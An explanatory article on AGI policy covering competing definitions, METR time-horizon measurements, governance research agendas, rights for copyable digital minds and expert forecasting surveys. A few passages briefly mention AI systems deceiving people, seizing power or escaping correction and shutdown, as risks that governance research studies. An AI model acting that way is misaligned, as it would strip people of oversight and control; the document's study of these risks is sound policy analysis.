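# Policy questions raised by prospective artificial general intelligence

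## What artificial general intelligence means and why it is studied before it exists

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most tasks, or at least most cognitive tasks, as well as people can. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in an article on military technology. A few years later, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel spread it among researchers who wanted to build machines with broad abilities, when most of the field worked on single problems such as chess. Several large companies now say they aim to build AGI. If they succeed, governments will have to decide how people get an income, who may build and release such systems, how to keep power dispersed, and how rival states can avoid disaster.

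People disagree about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

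### Three ways of drawing the line

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, reviewed nine existing definitions and proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. The grid separates breadth (how many kinds of task a system can handle) from performance (how well it does them compared with people). An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive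 tasks. It does not have to do physical work, and its cost is not considered.

The group placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level of general AI, a rating now of historical interest. Its classification of other people's definitions remains more useful. Most matched "competent" AGI, but OpenAI's matched "exceptional". One person may therefore use "AGI" to mean a system as capable as a mid-ranking professional, while another means one as capable as a professional in the top 1%. Ranking systems by percentile also requires human scores for comparison, but a follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), found that existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance.

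The definition that sits so high on the grid is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wages and prices offer a rough measure of that value. But Morris and colleagues objected that some of what people call intelligence has no clear market value, and that a system earns nothing until somebody deploys it, so a legal ban could keep a fully capable system from counting as AGI. The charter also leaves open whether physical work counts. OpenAI's wording has varied too. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the chief executive's statement of the mission, gives no definition.

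Forecasters need a more precise definition so that they can later tell who was right. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour.

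The definition uses human performance in 2025 as its standard, so the standard does not rise if professionals improve by using AI. Because it says "every", a system that beats nine in ten accountants and programmers but only eight in ten judges does not qualify. Nobody is likely to run such a test across all occupations, and the institute did not propose to. It asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so the most exact of the three definitions still depends on the panel's opinion. A footnote to the same survey defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Anyone quoting the panel's dates has to check which definition they refer to.

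### One imagined system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system called Clerk that works only through a computer. In every desk occupation, it beats nine in ten professionals on 95% of the tasks. Work that an employer would pay a person $100 to do costs $800 in computing when Clerk does it.

Clerk is an expert AGI on the DeepMind grid. It is not AGI by the panel's test, because it costs eight times as much as a person and the limit is five times. Whether it is AGI under OpenAI's charter depends on how much of the economy consists of nursing, building, cooking and other work that Clerk can't do without hands. If better chips halved its price to $400, Clerk would pass the panel's test without gaining any new abilities.

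Reliability is harder to define. Clerk's accounts might be better on average than almost any accountant's, while one set in twenty contains an invented figure with nothing to flag it. Its average could still place it at the 90th percentile, but an employer who has to check every set saves much less than that percentile suggests. Morris and colleagues insist that a system which is not reliably correct falls short on performance, but neither they nor OpenAI nor the panel state what failure rate is tolerable, so whoever scores the tasks has to decide.

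How much these differences matter depends on the policy question. For incomes, price matters a great deal because few employers will replace a $100 worker with an $800 machine, and so does physical work, because displaced office staff might look for jobs there. Neither matters much for misuse. If Clerk can help an attacker break into a bank or design a pathogen, the attacker needs it only once and may gladly pay eight times the going rate, so a misuse researcher who used the panel's definition would start worrying too late. A high price may even worsen the concentration of power, because only a few governments and firms could afford to run Clerk in large numbers.

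### Capability, adoption and superintelligence

All of this concerns what a system can do, not what people use it for. Morris and colleagues deliberately left use out of their grid so that laws and social attitudes would not affect a technical measurement, but those influences are what matter most to a finance ministry. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) draws on the study of earlier general-purpose technologies to argue that a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and gives rise to complementary inventions. OpenAI calls the gap between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang". Its *AI for human agency* reports that the company's typical power user consumes seven times as much computing as its typical user. OpenAI sells the computing, so it has an interest in seeing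 the gap as a problem, but the gap itself is plausible.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It differs from AGI in its level of ability, which is separate from generality. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI really mean superintelligence. Confusing the two matters for policy because they raise different problems. A workforce of machines as good as skilled professionals raises questions about taxes, wages and liability that governments know how to approach, even if they have no answers yet. If machines were far beyond any human expert, it is not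 obvious that people could check their work or correct them when they go wrong.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The most quoted measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The researchers time people on a set of largely software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve of its success rate against human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By early March 2026 it had reached roughly 12 hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. From 2019 through 2025 it had doubled a little less than twice a year. In November 2026, Kinniment,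 Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

As METR (2026) explained in January, a 12-hour horizon means that a model can replace 12 hours of human labour with a 50% chance of success. It does not mean that the model works unattended for 12 hours, since the model is usually much faster. The estimates also have wide error bars. METR put the previous model in the series, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

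Outside checks suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

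Measuring horizons at a 50% success rate overstates the models' usefulness to anyone who needs dependable work. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"), reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR gave an earlier Anthropic model a longer horizon, three hours, at 80%, so the task sets probably differ, but a steep drop is to be expected. Horizons are even shorter in real workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

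Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company's account, relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Progress has been slower on tasks that require judgment. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

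There are signs that AI progress is speeding up. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, before any further training, predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. One company's code is a narrow sample, and better prediction does not necessarily bring a proportionate improvement in the models' work. Still, OpenAI expects the acceleration to continue, and its *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

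### Why the questions come before the system

This speed is the main reason for studying AGI policy in advance. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of roughly 12 hours, and Cotra judged the software forecasts "much too conservative". Tax reforms and treaties take years, long enough for time horizons to double several times even at the pace of 2019 to 2025. Governments also cannot wait for experts to agree that AGI is near, given that the median expert on the forecasting panel, asked a few months before Brockman's remark, expected it around 2050 if it came this century.

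Critics reply that the word is too vague to build policy on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considered, only the performance-based family supported the claim. The psychometric approach of *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems across ten domains of human cognition, did not support it, and gave GPT-5, then a leading model, 57%. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding. But the paper is still right that whoever sets the definition also decides when a regulation or contract takes effect.

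*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that calling a system $A$ AGI is meaningless until someone specifies four things, written $\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$: a family of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, the mix $\mu$ in which they occur, a measure of performance $\Pi$ and a budget of resources $B$. A small change in the mix can mean that a system no longer counts as AGI. Suppose a system called Clerk scores 0.96 on paperwork and 0.10 on calming angry customers, and needs an average of 0.90 to pass. Clerk averages 0.917 and passes if angry customers make up 5% of the tasks, but averages 0.874 and fails if they make up 10%.

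Another objection is that vagueness about AGI serves particular interests. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes AGI as "deep hype", a promise set so far in the future that nobody can check it, which keeps investment flowing and presents private companies as the proper stewards of the future while democratic oversight weakens. The worry about who gets to define the future still applies, but the claim that nobody can check the promise is partly outdated, because anyone can now test much of what the leading systems do. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

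The usual answer is to tie policy to stated abilities rather than to the label. A rule can apply once a system can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, or once it does a given share of an occupation's tasks below a given cost. The panel's definition already supplies most of what Majumdar asks for. Lawmakers have also avoided the label, but they have not replaced it with abilities. The rules that METR summarises for laboratory staff, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Those two laws identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. OpenAI and Microsoft have also replaced a contract clause triggered by AGI with a fixed term, according to Huxiu.

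Basing policy on specific abilities addresses the criticism that AGI is a vague concept better than the criticism that it is hype, because someone still has to choose the test. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. A law with a threshold of 80% would have to specify which software to use, because the model would reach the threshold only with the adapter.

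## Listing the policy questions and choosing which to study

AGI policy raises more questions than one person or institute could answer. Some lists of these questions come from surveys, such as one in which the Millennium Project, a futures think tank, asked experts 22 questions. Others come from researchers who tried to map the whole subject.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, gives one of the longer lists of questions. It sorts them into three clusters and compares them to the problems of building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it is to make safe, and is compared to the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" includes inequality, surveillance, competition between national industries and the danger of an arms race, and is compared to conflict between developers, residents and businesses.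 "Ideal governance" covers the values that institutions should serve and the institutions that would serve them, and is compared to the city's master plan. Slides from a later talk by Dafoe, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), add a fourth heading, "policy", for turning long-term goals into near-term action.

Most practical questions span several clusters. If governments wanted a treaty against dangerous training runs, they would need to know whether inspectors could detect a violation (technical), whether rivals would sign (politics) and what the treaty ought to allow (ideal governance).

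Dafoe wrote for readers who put extreme risks first, and this shaped his list. He names four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI systems whose aims conflict with human values, and competition so fierce that everyone sacrifices what they value to keep up. Unemployment, which a labour ministry would have put near the top, appears only further down, under politics.

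Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, sorts published work by its purpose:

- Problem-clarifying work estimates the facts that make the task easy or hard: what AI will be able to do, who will build and use it, and what laws, public attitudes and state capacity already exist.
- Option-identifying work asks who could act, what levers they hold and how others might influence them.
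- Prescriptive work argues for particular measures, such as licences for developers or a pause in development.

A newcomer can use the review to find the research that a proposal depends on. For example, someone who wants to argue for licences can look up whether anybody has studied which companies would need one and which agency could enforce it. The review also shows gaps in the research, because Maas left topics without sources where the search had found little. But it shows the gaps as of 2023, and Maas estimated that it captured at best about 70% of the work on many questions, partly because much of that work is unpublished.

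### The vector field method

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, derived their list from the ways in which a world with superintelligent AI would differ from the present one. People disagree about what policy is for. Without trying to settle that disagreement, Bostrom and colleagues asked how each person's view of policy should shift, whatever it was to begin with. Their approach can be pictured as a vector field, which in mathematics attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way the new circumstances push somebody who holds it.

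The researcher first describes a scenario. Bostrom and colleagues assume cheap machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and they do not argue that this is likely. The researcher then lists the special circumstances of that world, the features that are missing or much weaker today. For each circumstance $Y$, the researcher picks an objective, such as economic equality, and lets $X$ stand for the emphasis that somebody thinks governments should give it now. The emphasis that the same person should want under $Y$ is

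$$f_Y(X)$$

If $f_Y(X)$ is larger than $X$ for nearly everyone, the circumstance pushes policy towards equality for socialists and libertarians alike. If $f$ gives every ideology an unrelated answer, it is no more than a "lookup table" and the method has failed. A circumstance might also give each of two countries more reason to attack the other, but the researcher rejects "attack each other more" as a policy because neither country would want both to follow it.

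Paying everyone in the world $40,000 a year would have cost about $300 trillion in 2018, nearly four times the world's output that year. If output grew 75-fold, the same payment would take 5% of it, so someone willing to give up only that share could fund it in full. As wealth grows, it becomes less important that the powerful be very generous and more important that they be at least slightly generous. Bostrom and colleagues call the goal of ensuring at least slight generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

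### Working it through for minds that can be copied

Suppose some AI systems are persons in whatever sense matters morally, and can copy themselves. Human populations change slowly, and the law implicitly depends on this. People are allowed to have as many children as they can, the state supports children whose parents don't, and every adult citizen gets a vote.

If the number of copies of one digital citizen doubled every day, there would be nearly 17 million after 24 days, enough to outvote a country with 10 million human voters. If the state owed each copy support, the welfare system would collapse. If the copies had to support themselves, competition among them could push their pay down to the bare cost of running them, which economists call a Malthusian outcome. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a democracy would have to refuse some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of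 new persons, or let voting power go to whoever can pay for the most copies.

An egalitarian will object to votes that money can buy. A libertarian who thinks the state should not regulate reproduction may find that other people's copies have voted to tax away everyone's property. Someone who believes that more happy lives make a better world might welcome a billion copies, but not a billion living at subsistence. These people would want different limits, some of them very loose, but all have reason to accept more control over the creation of digital minds than over human families, and to want it agreed in advance. Someone who denies that a digital mind could be a person has much less reason to want such control, since they can deny digital minds the vote without regret. Even then, a large and capable digital workforce might win political influence.

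The arrow does not show how strict the limits should be. Bostrom and colleagues mention a rule that anyone creating a mind must first set aside enough money for it to live on. Another option is to split the original's vote each time it is copied, so the 17 million would share one vote.

The directions can also conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to act quickly and decisively on a global scale, and they also want to stop power from concentrating, but they offer no way to trade one off against the other. Not every direction is as neutral as they hoped. For example, their goal of quick progress towards safe superintelligence will not appeal to people who think nobody should build it.

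Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, objects that the vector field's directions alone do not set conditions that an acceptable arrangement has to meet. Rost proposes six conditions, among them that people can hold the governing institution to account and can shut it down, and rejects any arrangement that fails even one. In Rost's assessment, a superintelligent AI with limited authority to govern fails four. Rost thinks better institutional design could repair two of those failures but not the other two, which are that citizens cannot follow the system's reasons and cannot effectively contest its decisions. The six conditions are more useful for judging a finished proposal than for finding policy questions, which the vector field does well.

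### Four problems

Applied to other differences, the method leads to four problems that governments would face.

Machines that replace most labour would shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. Most people, whatever they think of inequality now, would have more reason to want income that does not depend on a job. Building such machines also exposes everyone to risk, including people who never agreed to it, which strengthens the case for public control over who may build and release them.

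Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse an order. Automated forces would remove that check, and a developer with a long lead might gain a decisive advantage. Anyone who does not expect to gain that advantage has reason to want power dispersed. States that fear losing a race to develop AGI may neglect safety, so even hostile governments would benefit from agreements that they might not bother to negotiate today.

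The four problems of income, release, power and rivalry overlap. For example, publishing a model's parameters spreads power but also makes misuse harder to prevent. The list is also incomplete. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add the ownership of resources in space and the effect of highly persuasive AI on public reasoning.

### Whether AI systems could have moral claims

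The example of copied minds assumed that an AI system can be a person. Nobody knows whether this is true, because there is no agreed account of what makes anything conscious. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computation that is wrong in itself, such as running a sentient mind that suffers. They add that developers could commit mind crime by accident, since training often creates large numbers of agents, and that the victims would have no face or voice to arouse sympathy. An AI system's behaviour is also poor evidence of whether it is conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to sell companions that act as if they have feelings, and also to train systems to deny having feelings, whether or not they have them.

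This raises policy questions about welfare and rights. Governments might restrict which digital minds anyone may create, or what developers may do to them. They might also let digital minds own property, earn wages or choose to be switched off. Governments could grant too much or too little. Freedoms for AI systems could make it easier for them to take control from people or, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest, give them less reason to deceive people and seize power. Protections against cruel treatment look easier to reverse than voting rights, so they are a more sensible place to start under this much uncertainty.

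### Choosing a question

Dafoe's agenda advises researchers to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their skills. For AGI policy, it helps to ask more specifically how much is at stake, whether the question has to be settled before AGI arrives, and whether research could change a decision.

Timing is one test for choosing which questions to study. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI could solve some problems for us later, but some problems will arrive before that help does, and some solutions will no longer be available by then. An agreement to share power is the clearest example of a solution that has to come early. Bostrom and colleagues argue that while nobody knows who will lead, everyone has a reason to insure against losing. A clear winner would have little reason to sign such an agreement.

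It is harder to judge whether research could change a decision. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its findings, such as expertise and trusted advisers. The history of nuclear weapons gives this some support. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others to foresee an arms race, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on personalities and technical details that no early plan could have included. Still, the 80% is one researcher's guess, and people could use it to justify almost any project. Researchers can be stricter by writing down the decision, who will make it, and a finding that would change that person's mind.

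Two possible questions to study are how to share votes among digital minds that can copy themselves and how to keep several independent companies able to offer frontier AI. Their stakes are similar, since the answer to either could determine who governs.

The question about companies is more urgent than the question of whether digital minds should vote. A legislature can keep digital minds off the electoral roll until it has an answer. That might wrong some of them, but a later legislature could correct it. If they were given the vote and copies became a majority, that majority would be unlikely to vote itself out of power. Waiting is riskier with companies, because one far ahead of its rivals could use its lead to block the rules meant to restrain it. Research is also more likely to affect the question about companies, since competition authorities already decide on mergers, while no parliament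 is about to vote on giving copies the ballot. If a study found that newcomers lack chips but have plenty of talent, the authorities would choose a different remedy.

Most researchers should therefore choose the question about companies. A philosopher who knows voting theory but not competition law might reasonably choose the other question, which fewer people are likely to study, and could improve it by narrowing it to what evidence of suffering should oblige a company to stop a training procedure. Companies train models every day, so work on the narrower question could influence their decisions.

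### Two common mistakes

An AI system can match professionals at one task long before another, and can be capable for years before it is cheap. AGI may therefore not arrive on a particular day, as a study of what governments should do "when AGI arrives" assumes it will. Dafoe's 2020 essay contrasts the picture of a single superintelligent agent with two others. In one, many different AI systems together exceed human abilities. In the other, AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and changes wages, warfare and surveillance even if no single system is very powerful.

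Where researchers look for ways to intervene depends on how they expect AI to cause harm. If one AI system matters above all others, the place to intervene is the laboratory that builds it, shortly before release. But a technology can also cause harms that nobody intended and no single person could have prevented, as the combustion engine did with suburban sprawl and climate change. Harms of that kind call for work on institutions far from any laboratory. Researchers can also go too far in assuming that change will be gradual. Dafoe's 2018 agenda warns that if progress were sudden and broad enough, most of the important abilities would appear at about the same time, and research on their order would be wasted. In a good study, researchers state which of these cases they assume.

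The other mistake is to treat present and future harms as competitors. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that AGI and superintelligence receive outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to the University of Zurich, people who encountered apocalyptic warnings remained aware of present threats. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not show that legislators' time or research money can cover both as easily. A ministry with three AI specialists, for example, still has to choose what they work on.

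Often, though, the same work applies to both current and future AI. For example, courts will need to decide who pays when an AI agent causes harm, both for today's agents and for much more capable ones. Dafoe adds in his agenda that governments can agree on principles more easily now, while the stakes are relatively low.

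## Asking experts what will happen and what should be done

Once researchers have chosen a question, they usually need to know how soon the problem might arrive and what governments could do about it. Nobody has data from a world with AGI, so many researchers survey experts. Some surveys collect forecasts, which can eventually be checked against what happens. Others collect recommendations, which are harder to check because people who agree on the facts may still want different things.

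### Designing a survey of forecasts

People who run forecasting surveys must choose whom to ask, how to describe the event, whether to ask for years or probabilities, and how to combine the answers. These choices can shift the result by decades. The best illustration, now mostly of historical interest, is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported what 2,778 AI researchers predicted in October 2023.

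All the participants had recently published at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Choosing participants this way stops organisers from picking people who share their views, and most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But publishing on AI does not make someone good at forecasting, or at judging the laws and markets that also affect AI, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The mix of nationalities also affects the results, because participants with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

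Wording made a bigger difference. Some participants estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The date for occupations is 69 years later, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job.

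The question about tasks produced a forecast of 24 years, and the question about occupations produced one of 93. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may make full automation seem further away. In a third method, participants estimated how far their own research area had come towards human performance since they joined it. At that rate, the median area would get there in 19 years.

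Half the participants saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half saw fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. On the question about tasks, the people given probabilities put a 50% chance at 17 years, while those given dates put it at 34. Neither format is obviously better, so the researchers used both and merged the results.

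To combine the answers, they fitted a smooth curve of rising probability to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Other surveys report the median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. Their mean is 35% and their median is 10%. A confident minority moves the mean much more than the median, so a reader comparing two surveys needs to check which one each survey used.

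Expert opinion can also change quickly. Between surveys in 2016 and 2022, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, it had moved to 2047.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people every month and asks them to explain their answers. This can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which a survey of different people each time cannot. The panel has 339 experts (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), and about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the general public answer the same questions.

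The experts are less technical than those in the 2023 survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of them answered the second round: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. This breadth is useful for questions about jobs or regulation, but less clearly so for predicting what the next model will be able to do.

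Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

News reports are likely to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which is wrong. The year 2050 is the middle of the forecast only among futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance, the reader has to multiply:

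$$P(\text{by 2039}) \approx 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.20$$

$$P(\text{by 2050}) \approx 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The overall chance reaches 60% in 2065, so it passes 50% around 2057 or 2058 if it rises steadily in between. The 20% chance by 2039 may matter more for policy than the chances at any later date, because a tax or pension reform that started today would still be fairly new in 2039.

These products are approximate because the product of two medians may not equal the median of the individual products. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 10% chance by 2039. Ben gives 80% and 60%, and Cara gives 50% and 25%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But multiplying each person's two answers gives 9.5%, 48% and 12.5%, with a median of 12.5%. Calculating the exact median would require each panelist's pair of answers.

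The question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for years should give a later date. The post gives two definitions of AGI. The 2050 date appears beside the one in the main text, so it is probably based on that definition.

### What the panel expects to go wrong

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered harm. Many of its questions depend on how fast AI advances, so the panel uses three scenarios for the end of 2030. Each describes what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

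In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours and can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student, but it rarely solves hard scientific problems. Robots can slowly load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. The moderate scenario lies between the two.

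The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe caused by AI:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, so AI would account for most of that risk.

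A world with slow AI progress would differ from one with rapid progress in other ways too, so the numbers do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Progress might be slow because governments had agreed on strict controls, or because a war had cut off the supply of chips, and the risk would not be the same in both cases. To learn what a particular policy would achieve, researchers would have to ask experts about that policy.

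Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance of one by then. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

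The panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of them, China and Russia, that way; the other eight include the United States, India, Japan and Germany. The median expert expected the number to stay about the same until 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two more would become authoritarian and a 5% chance that three or more would.

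The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting an initial release because the models had already been released. Many people interested in whether governments would intervene would have counted it, so anyone who quotes the 50% should also quote the words "initial public release".

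### How wording misleads

The largest known effect of wording comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work. After running a tournament on existential risk in 2022, the institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. The institute then showed people from the same sample examples of known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million.

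A 5% probability is 750,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the first means 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. A government's choice between these figures could determine whether it can justify almost any precaution or none.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered. People who see a percentage may feel that 1% is the lowest sensible answer, and people who have just read about lightning may look for something rarer still. The follow-up also tested only members of the public. Experts who already have a view and superforecasters who regularly work with probabilities are probably harder to sway. Until someone tests those groups, the 0.08% in Wave 9 is best read as "very small".

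The other case concerns the panel's three scenarios. The panel's white paper first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes.

The difference is easy to miss, and the two numbers can be far apart. One panelist may be certain that opinion will split, with 23% choosing "rapid". Another may see a 23% chance of a change so dramatic that everybody chooses it, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23%. Somebody who gives rapid progress only a 10% chance might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. That person's best answer is

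$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.27$$

or almost three times their actual belief.

Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the paper in December 2025. The institute asked its unusual question because it can count the votes in 2030 and score the forecasts against them, whereas nobody can score a private belief about whether progress was "rapid". But at least one panelist admitted to misreading the question, so the answers probably mix forecasts of the vote with personal beliefs, and it would have been better to ask for both separately.

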